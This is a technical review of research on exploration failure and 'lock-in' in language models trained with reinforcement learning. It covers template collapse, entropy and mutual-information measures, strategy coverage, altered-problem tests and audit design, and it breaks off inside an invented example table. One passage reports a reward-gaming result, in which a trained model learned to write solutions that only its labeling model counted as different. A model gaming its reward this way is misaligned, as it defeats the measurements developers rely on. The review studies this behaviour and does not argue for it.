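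The gains from splitting the queries are good evidence of in-task lock-in. A single attempt could include exactly the same 48 queries as four short ones, so splitting them can't help an ideal searcher. It can help a searcher that commits early and gains little from later queries. If $q(N)$ is the chance of success with $N$ queries, four separate attempts are better when

$$1-\big(1-q(N/4)\big)^4 > q(N)$$

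Suppose a model succeeds 15% of the time with 12 queries and 30% of the time with 48 queries. If it instead makes four independent attempts of 12 queries each, at least one succeeds about 48% of the time. The model has the same ability in both cases, but each new attempt starts without the choices made in earlier ones.

Replacing the full history with a summary also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HillSearch score, from 0.33 to 0.62 with six summaries. The summaries listed the unexplored parts of the curve and included a question about whether the search was stuck, so they may have helped by giving hints as well as by removing distracting text.

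These tasks are designed so that committing early leads to worse results, and the researchers wrote the programs knowing how the tasks worked. The models' shortfall here therefore doesn't show how large it would be in ordinary work, where the first good answer is often enough.

### Longer tasks and newer models

In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could discover hidden rules, such as how an invented organism inherits its traits. They report that people scored higher than the models they tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B). They attribute many of the failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent keeps to its early assumptions and tries only a narrow range of actions.

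Giving GLM-4.5 more steps didn't reliably help. In a grid world with five hidden rules, its score peaked at 7.30 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. Scores generally improved when the agent cleared its history as the context filled up and continued from its own notes. Summaries had a similar effect in the search tasks, but the improvement could also mean that very long histories confuse the model.

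Luo and colleagues also show, as evidence of locking, that GLM-4.5's token entropy fell as a task went on. But an agent's text may become more predictable simply because it keeps using the same tools and formats.

They also varied the number of hidden rules in the grid world and concluded that long tasks are the main difficulty. GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% of the maximum with one rule to 14.1% with two and 5.62% with five. But these percentages work out to 0.34, 0.28 and 0.28 rules per run, so the agent found almost the same number each time, and its score fell because there were more to find. It may have stopped looking after its first discovery, which would be lock-in, or it may have been able to discover only the easiest kind of rule, which would not be.

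*Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures exploration by placing agents in three text-based environments for up to 100 steps without giving them a goal. It calculates what share of a predefined list of important states, objects and locations each agent discovers. To test whether the discoveries are useful, a fixed model, Qwen3-4B, then attempts tasks in the same environments. Existing models explored poorly by this measure, and poor exploration sometimes made later performance worse. The measure is useful for comparing agents, but a low score isn't in itself a sign of lock-in, because an agent without a goal has no failing strategy to abandon.

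Language models can overcome poor exploration. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best frontier model at the test's release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. The model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the context.

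This rise makes it risky to apply results from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to current models. The difference between Astra's two scores fits the evidence that what an agent keeps in its context affects how well it explores. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model abandons a failing plan. A model could score well by choosing better plans at the start and still be slow to abandon a bad one in a ten-hour project.

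### Does reinforcement learning make agents greedy?

None of the studies above isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, but Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) do so for small models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They used multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and tries to maximize its total reward. They first tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

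The models were greedy, meaning they settled on the best of the few options they had tried. With ten options and 50 choices, the smallest model tried 40% of the options on average and the larger two tried 65%. They tried few new options after the first ten choices. Without written reasoning, all three tried only 25%. The smallest model also tended to repeat whatever option appeared most often in its history, even if its rewards were low, while the largest mostly avoided this.

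The researchers then asked the 27-billion-parameter model to follow a standard rule for exploration, called upper confidence bound (UCB). In its usual form, the rule chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is option $a$'s average reward so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has chosen it, and $t$ is the total number of choices. After 20 choices, an option that the agent has chosen ten times with an average reward of 0.5 has a value of 1.27. An option chosen twice with an average of 0.2 has a value of 1.93, so the rule selects it despite its lower average.

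The model identified the right option in 87% of its written calculations. When the calculation was correct, it chose that option only 21% of the time and the best option it had already tried 58% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. The agent in the HumanEval run also worked out an alternative but did not act on it. It wrote scripts for reinforcement learning and never launched the training.

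Next, they trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, using a PPO-style update and a KL penalty. The rewards came from the bandits, not human preferences, with a penalty for invalid answers. After training, both models earned rewards closer to what they would have earned by always choosing the best option. The 2-billion-parameter model's coverage of the ten options had fallen by the 10,000th update, but by the 30,000th it was 12 percentage points higher than before training. An extra reward for trying each new option raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%.

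So reinforcement learning can make an agent less greedy, as it did here. One likely reason is that exploring could increase the total reward within the task. Suppose a known option gives an average reward of 0.5, and an untried one has a 20% chance of giving 0.8 and otherwise gives 0.3. Trying it once loses 0.1 on average. If one try reveals its value, the agent gains an average of 0.06 on each remaining choice, which makes up for the loss after two more choices. Training on the total reward from 50 choices can therefore reinforce exploration.

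*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) suggests that agents learn too little about their surroundings because developers usually optimise them to finish tasks in few steps. This incentive could also explain why a coding agent keeps refining its first plan. But the paper's explanation is an interpretation of how finished agents behave, and the study did not train agents with and without the incentive. The bandit experiment covers small models and tasks of only 50 short choices, so it can't establish what causes lock-in in agents that work for hours.

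## Which measurements reveal lock-in, and which miss it?

Developers usually watch the average reward and the policy entropy during training, but both can look healthy while a model's reasoning gets worse. The reward depends on results, so it can keep rising after the model has stopped adapting its reasoning to the problem. Entropy depends on how much the responses to one prompt vary, so it can stay high when the model chooses among a few stock passages that it uses for every prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. They studied it mainly in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on games and mathematics with rule-based rewards, so their evidence concerns outcome-based RL, not RLHF.

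### Two kinds of variety

Let $X$ be the text that the model has read when it starts to reason, and $Z$ the reasoning it then writes. The total variety of the reasoning splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z \mid X)$ is the entropy of the reasoning for a fixed input, averaged over inputs. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, or equivalently how much someone could learn about the input from the reasoning alone.

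The table shows an example of each of the four regimes that Wang and colleagues distinguish. The examples use four equally common prompts, and entropy is in bits. A trace is one written piece of reasoning.

| Regime | Example | Total variety | Input dependence | Variety for a fixed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Each prompt has four traces of its own | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
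| Compressed reasoning | Each prompt has one trace of its own | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Template collapse | All prompts share four templates evenly | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Low-entropy collapse | All prompts share one template | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compressed reasoning and template collapse have the same total variety, but traces carry no information about the prompt under template collapse, whereas any trace is enough to identify the prompt under compressed reasoning. Training logs normally track variety for a fixed input, which is higher under template collapse, so template collapse would look healthier. In a partial collapse, where two of the prompts share one pair of templates and the other two share another pair, input dependence and variety for a fixed input are 1 bit each.

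Template collapse and lock-in can occur separately, so measuring how strongly a model's reasoning depends on the input can't settle whether the model is locked in. A model may use algebra for every problem even if geometry would earn more reward, yet its reasoning depends strongly on the input because its equations contain each problem's numbers. Template reasoning depends little on the input, but it may not reduce reward if the written reasoning has little effect on what the model does, as seemed to be the case in the Sokoban experiment described earlier.

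### Matching reasoning to prompts

Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from a training batch:

1. Take $P$ prompts and sample $G$ traces for each.
2. Calculate the log-probability that the model gives to every trace under every prompt, $L_{i,k,j} = \log \pi(Z_{i,k} \mid X_j)$, where $Z_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th trace for prompt $i$.
3. Match each trace to the prompt under which it is most likely.

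Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces that this procedure matches to the right prompt. If a trace has a log-probability of −60 under its own prompt and −75 or lower under the others, the match succeeds. Under complete template collapse, each trace fits every prompt equally well, so matching is no better than chance and retrieval accuracy falls to $1/P$, where $P$ is the number of prompts. That is 1.56% with 64 prompts and 12.5% with the eight used in the main experiments.

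A second measure estimates the mutual information per token:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\Big(L_{i,k,i} - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j} e^{L_{i,k,j}}\Big)$$

Here $|Z_{i,k}|$ is the number of tokens in the trace. The bracket compares the trace's probability under its own prompt with its average probability over all prompts, and is close to zero for a template.

Neither measure requires a second model, but both require scoring every trace under every prompt, which means 1,024 scores for eight prompts with 16 traces each. Both measures also have a ceiling, because the average includes the right prompt and so the bracket can't exceed $\log P$, or 3 bits for eight prompts. A trace that only restates the problem could reach that ceiling without any useful reasoning. The estimate also rises if traces get shorter while the bracket stays the same, which matters because reasoning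 often shortens during training.

### Does input dependence predict performance?

In an unfiltered run, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy rose sharply. A developer watching only for a drop in entropy would have had no warning, but one watching for any sudden change might have.

Wang and colleagues also compared runs with different KL penalties, entropy bonuses (extra reward for keeping entropy high) and amounts of data filtering. One version of the mutual-information estimate had a Spearman correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical.

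A correlation of 0.39 is modest, since it means the ranking by input dependence accounts for about 15% (0.39²) of the variation in the ranking by success. The figure is also the best result from several related, noisy measures, so it is likely to be too high. Wang and colleagues conclude that entropy points in the wrong direction, but correlations this weak can't support that. Distinguishing −0.14 from zero would take about 200 independent runs.

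Their comparison of filters on Sokoban is less favourable to retrieval accuracy. Of the 12 versions, the one with the highest success rate (45%) had the lowest retrieval accuracy (36%), and the one with the lowest success rate (16%) had the highest retrieval accuracy (91%). The rank correlation across all 12 works out at about −0.16, but 12 runs are too few to rule out a modest positive relationship. The figures also come from each run's best step, so they don't test whether retrieval accuracy warns of a later collapse. At that step, the unfiltered version had a retrieval accuracy of 54%, far above chance, so its reasoning still depended on the input to some extent.

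Retrieval accuracy therefore seems more useful for detecting a sudden change within one run than for deciding which of two models reasons better. Reasoning length and format compliance are easier to measure but less informative. Reasoning length fell in all eight training runs that Wang and colleagues plotted, including one with their filter, so shorter reasoning isn't specific to template collapse. Some models followed the required output format almost perfectly while their input dependence was low.

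### Why reasoning might stop depending on the problem

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which all rollouts earn nearly the same reward. The gradient from the rewards is then small, but the gradients from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus keep their full strength because they do not depend on the rewards.

To test this, the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The reward gradient grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest, while the combined gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed about the same. The penalty and bonus therefore have more influence on prompts with low reward variance.

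An entropy bonus could reduce input dependence by adding more variety for a fixed input than it adds in total. For example, if it adds 0.5 bits of variety for a fixed input but only 0.2 bits of total variety, input dependence must fall by 0.3 bits. Wang and colleagues prove that if a share $\alpha$ of the reasoning comes from a template common to all prompts, at most a share $1-\alpha$ of the original input dependence remains.

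The case against the KL penalty is weaker. The penalty pulls the response to each prompt towards the reference model's response to that prompt, so it depends on the input. Another theorem in *RAGEN-2* shows that a policy close enough to the reference keeps nearly the same input dependence as the reference. In the training curves, runs that used KL or entropy regularisation as a remedy kept their input dependence stable, while the unfiltered baseline lost it.

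Noise may explain more of the collapse than regularisation does. When reward variance was close to zero, the reward gradient was still sizeable but carried almost no useful information. GRPO makes this worse because it amplifies small differences in reward.

Whatever the exact mechanism, there is good evidence that reward variance matters. In one experiment, the prompts in every batch were divided into quarters by reward variance, and each of four Sokoban runs trained on a different quarter. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and input-dependence scores were 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73. Entropy showed no such trend.

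### Filtering prompts by reward variance

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose skipping prompts with little reward variance. Before each update, the filter ranks the prompts by variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for at least 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6.5, 3, 0.3, 0.2 and four zeros, it keeps only the first two. On Sokoban, it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight.

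With PPO, the filter raised the 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. It made almost no difference on two mathematics tasks where the model already scored above 90%. Across 40 comparisons with different algorithms, models and tasks, the best score rose in 30, stayed the same in two and fell in eight.

The Sokoban gain depends partly on a weak baseline. In a separate set of runs, the unfiltered model scored 15.6% with eight prompts and 16 rollouts each, and the filter raised this to 23.6%. With 32 prompts and four rollouts each, the same total number of rollouts, the unfiltered model scored 24.2% and the filter added only 3.2 points. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by using more prompts, although filtering also cut the time per step by 26% to 41%.

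Reward variance is a poor guide when the variance comes from luck. In FrozenLake, the agent's moves sometimes go wrong at random. Filtering by reward variance helped while up to half of the moves were random, but the advantage disappeared at 80% and above. With GRPO on the ordinary version of the game, filtering lowered the best score by 3 points.

The filter also can't correct an exploration failure. With a right-or-wrong reward and a success rate of $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time. If only a rare strategy solves a problem and no rollout uses it, the variance is zero and the filter discards the problem. Even if one rollout in 16 succeeds, the variance is only 0.059, so the filter may still drop the problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive filtering could narrow exploration.

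### When entropy can't change at all

Entropy can also miss a collapse under rewards learned from human preferences. The clearest example is in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. At each step the model predicts an average next state, and the procedure adds noise of a preset size. The entropy of a step depends only on the size of that noise, so training cannot change it. Yet after training, the pictures for a given prompt looked much more alike.

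Tan and colleagues instead measured variety in the features that another network extracts from the finished pictures, and found that this variety did fall. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because training can change their entropy. But entropy on text has a similar limitation, since it mostly reflects wording rather than method.

### Counting methods instead of wordings

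Even if we ignore wrong answers, entropy does not count strategies. *The Illusion of Diversity* defines effective entropy over correct responses only:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_y r(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Varied mistakes no longer raise the measure, but it mixes accuracy with variety. A model that splits evenly between two correct solutions has an effective entropy of 0.693. So does a model that gives each of those solutions a quarter of the time and is wrong otherwise. Rewording a solution also still counts as variety. The paper therefore counts strategies separately, and compares models on equal numbers of correct answers, since a larger sample has more chances to include another strategy.

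Lee and colleagues, whose definition of an approach depends on mathematical tools, set-up and viewpoint, found two reasons why text-based measures fail:

- Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their method, such as restated conditions and routine first steps. On the median problem the word overlap was 61%, which can hide a real difference in method.
- Different wording can make one method look like two. Someone can rewrite $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$ without changing the approach. Light rewording of this kind pushed solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches, both in embedding distance and in overlap between word pairs.

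The usual measures distinguished sets of solutions that used one approach from sets that used two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four.

To label solutions at scale, the researchers had GPT-5.2 group them by approach. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 test pairs, and disagreed on only two of the 64 pairs where both annotators had given the same answer. The other ten disagreements were among the 16 pairs on which the annotators differed, so the automated labels are good for clear cases but unreliable for borderline ones. The main conclusions held when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge.

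### What training does to the number of approaches

Lee and colleagues then measured coverage, the expected number of different approaches in 16 correct solutions to a problem. If a model uses two approaches equally often, its coverage is almost exactly 2. It falls to 1.81 when the split is 90 to 10 and to 1.15 when it is 99 to 1. Coverage therefore falls only slightly until one of the approaches has become quite rare.

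The table shows Qwen2.5 models before and after outcome-based RL. DIVER is a training method that adds a reward for variety, here variety in wording.

| Model | Correct in one attempt | Correct in at least one of 32 | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, base | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| 3B, GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| 3B, DIVER | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 |
| 7B, base | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
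| 7B, GRPO | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |
| 7B, DIVER | 38.4% | 72.2% | 1.52 |

Coverage fell although pass@32 rose, so a better pass@k score doesn't mean that a model has kept its range of strategies. But pass@32 was measured on a set of olympiad questions, and coverage on a different set of 150 problems, which have at least three known approaches and which every 3-billion-parameter model solved at least 16 times. Coverage may not fall in the same way on problems that the models find hard.

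DIVER shows that variety in wording can be misleading. Its text-based measure of variety increased during training, but about 81% of the increase came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. Both models ended up using fewer approaches than under plain GRPO.

A strategy label can also become less reliable when developers use it as a reward. In another experiment, a Qwen model labeled the approach each solution used, and solutions with rarer approaches received higher rewards. Coverage fell by 18% during training according to the Qwen model's labels, but by 38%, to below the level of plain GRPO, according to labels from GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training. The trained model had apparently learned to write solutions that only the Qwen model labeled as different.

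A model that uses fewer approaches is not necessarily locked in, since the remaining ones may be the best. But Lee and colleagues found that variety had some practical value. Among sets of solutions with the same size and average quality, those that covered more approaches gained more from voting and similar methods. Fine-tuning a model to look for several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives, which corresponds to the second condition for lock-in.

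### How many strategies can a finished model list?

Models can answer nearly every problem correctly and still use only some of the known methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, collected 80 American competition problems and grouped human solutions from an online forum into 217 strategies. They asked four leading models of early 2026 for one solution to each problem, and separately for several solutions using different strategies.

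| Model | Accuracy with one solution | Distinct valid strategies | Human strategies recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 184 | 150 (69%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 128 (59%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 130 (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 100 (46%) |

Together the models recovered 175 of the human strategies and added 50 valid ones that were not in the collection. Their recovery rate was lowest in geometry (72%) and highest in algebra (97%). Repeated runs found more strategies, but with smaller gains each time. On 20 of the problems, the total number found by the four models rose from 144 to 167 on the second run and 177 on the third. After three runs, the best single model had recovered 39 of 55 human strategies.

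The labels seem fairly reliable. Human coders agreed on 93.3% of their decisions about which strategies were present. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.865 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. If the same were true of the 80% agreement that Lee and colleagues report, their kappa would be only 0.6. Part of the difference may come from the task, because Yang and colleagues aligned the coders' lists of strategies before comparing them. Two AI coders then labelled the models' solutions, with a kappa of 0.805 between them, and people settled the disagreements.

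These results don't show that the models are less flexible than a person, since the 217 strategies came from a whole community and no individual attempted the same task. They also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they include no earlier versions of the models for comparison. The count measures which strategies a model can produce on request, not which it would choose unprompted. A model could list three methods when asked and otherwise use the same one every time, as expected from lock-in. The request itself may also interfere, since Claude's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 86.2% when the prompt asked for several strategies.

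### Comparing the measures

None of the measures below can establish lock-in alone, because they describe what a model does and not what another strategy would earn.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Progress or collapse in results | Better strategies that the model never tries | Training logs |
| Policy entropy | Loss of variety in the next token | Whether the variety concerns method or wording, or depends on the problem | Token probabilities |
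| Effective entropy | Spread over correct responses | The number of methods; changes in accuracy can hide changes in variety | Response probabilities and an answer checker |
| Retrieval accuracy and mutual-information estimates | Reasoning that ignores the problem | One fixed method applied to each problem's details | Written reasoning, and token probabilities under several prompts |
| Reward variance for one prompt | Prompts that teach the model little | Whether the rollouts are all good or all bad, and whether differences are luck | Several scored rollouts per prompt |
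| pass@k | Problems that the model can solve in several attempts | Which method solved them, and lucky guesses | Many samples and an answer checker |
| Embedding distance and Vendi score | Outputs that have become alike in content | One method in different words, or two methods in similar words | Sampled outputs and an embedding model |
| Strategy count or coverage | Loss of whole approaches | Whether the lost approaches were any better | Sampled solutions, a definition of strategy, and human or AI labels |
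| Switch rate | An agent that seldom changes its method | Whether a change would have helped | Logs of successive attempts |
| Action-selection and belief-tracking scores | Uninformative questions, or answers that the agent doesn't use | Whether the agent is able to do better | Logs of questions, replies and stated beliefs, and often the correct answer |
| Score when every reply is "Unknown" | How much an agent relies on the replies | Whether it asks poor questions or ignores good answers | Control over the simulated user |
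| Push from a user's suggestion | How far a suggestion moves the model's answer | Lock-in that has nothing to do with the user | Answer probabilities with and without the suggestion |

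## How would one show that a particular model is locked in?

A researcher can let the model solve some problems in its own way, make it use another strategy on similar problems, and compare the scores. If the other strategy scores much higher and the model rarely chooses it unaided, the model is probably locked in. The comparison needs controls, because a lack of ability, a wrong reward or unequal computation can produce similar results.

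### Testing the three conditions

The researcher should fix the reward, the definition of a strategy and the computing budget in advance. To show that a better strategy exists, the researcher should choose it on one set of problems and test it on another. Otherwise, a strategy that scored well by luck will look better than it is.

In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025), a model followed requests to use each of four reasoning strategies, and always picking the best one for each problem would have raised its accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a gain this large. If each strategy succeeded on a random half of the problems, at least one would succeed on 94% of them, a gain of 44 points, even though no strategy was better than the others. In a fair comparison, the model would also get four attempts at each problem with its usual strategy.

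A researcher can show that the model is able to carry out the alternative by asking for it, or by writing its opening and letting the model continue. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, supplied openings to DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which was trained by outcome-based RL to write proofs that the program Lean can check. The model had 16 attempts at each of 244 theorems.

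| What varied between attempts | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 38 |
| Wording of the instruction | 38 |
| Irrelevant comments | 25 |
| Hints about how to begin | 48 |
| Opening steps of the proof, plus one hint | 55 |

Over three seeds, the openings added 12.3 theorems on average. The model could evidently finish many proofs it rarely started, although some openings call Lean's automatic solvers, which may complete part of the proof. A much smaller change can also help. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied narrowing from supervised fine-tuning and recovered part of the lost pass@k by varying only the first tokens of the response.

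A supplied opening can also push a model into an approach that doesn't suit the problem. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with most of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. The model's preferred action matched the transplanted reasoning in 68.9% of cases. The researcher should therefore count how often the model succeeds, not how often it follows the opening, and also test an opening that begins the model's usual strategy.

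The third condition requires evidence against the usual strategy, which for an agent can be a record of failed work. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave finished models questions about invented people and organisations. Each agent started with a history of ten searches along a route that could not lead to the answer or, as a control, ten searches of about the same length on unrelated documents. The agent then had 12 tool calls, and counted as switching if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

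Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of trials with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the history of dead ends. So the length of the history accounts for 13 percentage points of the drop, and its content accounts for 63.5. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 points less often after dead ends than after neutral work, and one showed no difference. The study does not compare stages of training, so it can't show what caused the habit.

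Hypothetical questions may miss this behaviour. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) told gpt-oss-120B about past investment in a failing project and found essentially no effect on its choices, compared with an effect of about 35 points in people. The two studies tested different models, but testing with a record of actual work seems safer.

### Controls

Varying the user's stated view helps distinguish lock-in from sycophancy. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu added a wrong suggestion to the question and asked the model to check it. The table compares the effect of this suggestion with that of the dead ends.

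| Model | Fall in switching after dead ends | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 points | 34.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 points | 43.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 points | None detected |

The wrong suggestion greatly reduced Luna's accuracy, but dead ends had little effect on its choice of route. Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern, so a researcher who ran only one of these tests could misjudge either model.

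The conditions being compared also have to match in computation and length. Burton gave every condition the same number of attempts, and Xiao and Yu matched the length of the two histories. If the alternative strategy needs longer answers, the usual strategy should get extra attempts so that both use the same total number of tokens.

A researcher needs the checkpoints immediately before and after reinforcement learning to attribute lock-in to it. Burton blames reinforcement learning for the prover's narrowness because the pretrained base model proved no theorems. But this means the base model had no range of proofs that training could narrow, and Burton tested no checkpoint between it and the final model. Any fine-tuning between the two could have caused the narrowness.

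A single training run may also be unusual. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) ran the same supervised fine-tuning three times with different seeds. Two models scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. The results of reinforcement learning on code varied much less in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), where the standard deviation across three seeds was at most about one point. Lee and colleagues retrained their 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds and found that the loss of approaches was roughly four to seven times the standard deviation between seeds, so it was not an accident of one run.

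### Altering problems so that the usual method fails

Another test changes a familiar problem so that the usual method gives a wrong answer but a different method works. The researcher then knows that a better strategy exists.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. In one puzzle, the model is told that 12 coins are identical and then asked which one is heavier. The paper compares models that write long reasoning with versions of them, or related models, that don't. Its main score counts only attempts in which another model judged that the early reasoning showed an understanding of the altered conditions. This is meant to separate misreading a problem from understanding it and still using the familiar solution.

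The table gives results on the puzzles, with the figure for short reasoning before the figure for long reasoning.

| Models compared | All attempts correct | Correct when the conditions were understood |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 67.7% / 37.2% | 74.3% / 38.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 73.3% / 52.8% | 80.0% / 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off / on | 65.9% / 65.6% | 70.1% / 69.4% |
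| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.0% / 50.6% | 66.2% / 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct / QwQ-32B | 30.2% / 38.4% | 40.9% / 39.1% |

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case. The same weights solved far more puzzles with thinking off, so the model was able to solve them but failed because of its habit of reasoning at length. But the user sets the thinking mode, so the test doesn't show which mode the model would choose. It also doesn't compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which part of that training is responsible.

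The main score can be misleading when models differ in how often they understand the problem. QwQ-32B solved more puzzles than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but scored slightly lower in the last column. QwQ-32B understood the conditions in 98% of attempts and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 73%, so the column compares the models on different subsets of attempts.

The mathematics results are less reliable because the answer key contains errors. The paper prints six of the altered mathematics problems, and three have faulty answers. One asks for the solutions of

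$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1}=2$$

and lists both 3 and −1, although the fraction is undefined at −1. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of an expression that can equal 1/84, and a third asks for a minimum that doesn't exist. A model that reasons carefully could lose marks for being right.

Long reasoning is also useful on ordinary problems. Cutting Qwen3-32B's thinking short raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. A habit that fails on altered problems may therefore be a good policy for the problems the model is usually given.

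Newer models show a similar weakness when they answer quickly. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered riddles. People solved 50.5% and 80.5%, respectively. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

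The models were more likely to fail on an altered riddle if they had memorised the original. However, none of them used a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the study provides little evidence about models that reason at length. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped looking for a trick when there wasn't one, so not all models have this habit.

Altering a problem also makes it less familiar, which could lower scores even if the model is not locked in. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) controls for this by altering each of 279 problems in two ways, with a simple change that leaves the learned method valid and a hard change that makes it fail. A larger drop in scores on the hard version is better evidence that the model is using the learned method out of habit, provided the new method is not more difficult.

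Warning a model about altered problems helps only partly. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) gave models solved examples of other altered problems, but a gap of more than 30% between the altered and original problems remained. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) also found large drops in performance on 149 variants of classic puzzles, with models often reproducing the stock solution. To turn any of these tests into a test for lock-in, a researcher would add a condition in which the model is told which method to use.

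### When the model no longer follows the instruction

If a model fails when told to use the alternative, training may have weakened its response to the instruction without removing the underlying skill. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* using questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism.

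They trained models towards one side using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF. The preferences came from the dataset's labels rather than human comparisons. For each method and model, there were 12 runs, one for each side of six value dimensions. At every checkpoint they measured three things on questions held out of training:

- The default is the side that the model chooses without instructions.
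- Steerability is the share of questions on which it follows instructions to take either side.
- Recognition is the share on which it can tell which answer expresses which side.

With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all questions, which Dierking and colleagues call default collapse. Steerability and recognition declined as training continued, and both ended near zero in Llama-3.1. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty increased the loss of steerability. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed to recognise the matching answer to that question, so refusal explains only a small part of the loss.

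The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama-3.1 models briefly on recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, while the default largely stayed the same. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may have helped. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing answer in a multiple-choice question could still argue for it in their own words.

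In these experiments, the trained side was the one that earned the reward, so default collapse was not lock-in. The RLHF runs also calculated the expected reward exactly over the answer options, without sampling, so failed search did not cause the collapse. Given these results, a researcher testing for an ability should try other formats, supplied openings and perhaps brief fine-tuning if an instruction fails. Rapid recovery suggests that the skill was still there, especially if the same fine-tuning doesn't help a model known to lack it.

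### A worked audit

The following figures are invented. A developer tests a model on mathematics problems, using the same correctness checker that supplied the reward in training. Each condition uses a different random set of 200 problems.

| Condition | Solved | Used the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice | 82 (41%) | 6 (3%) |
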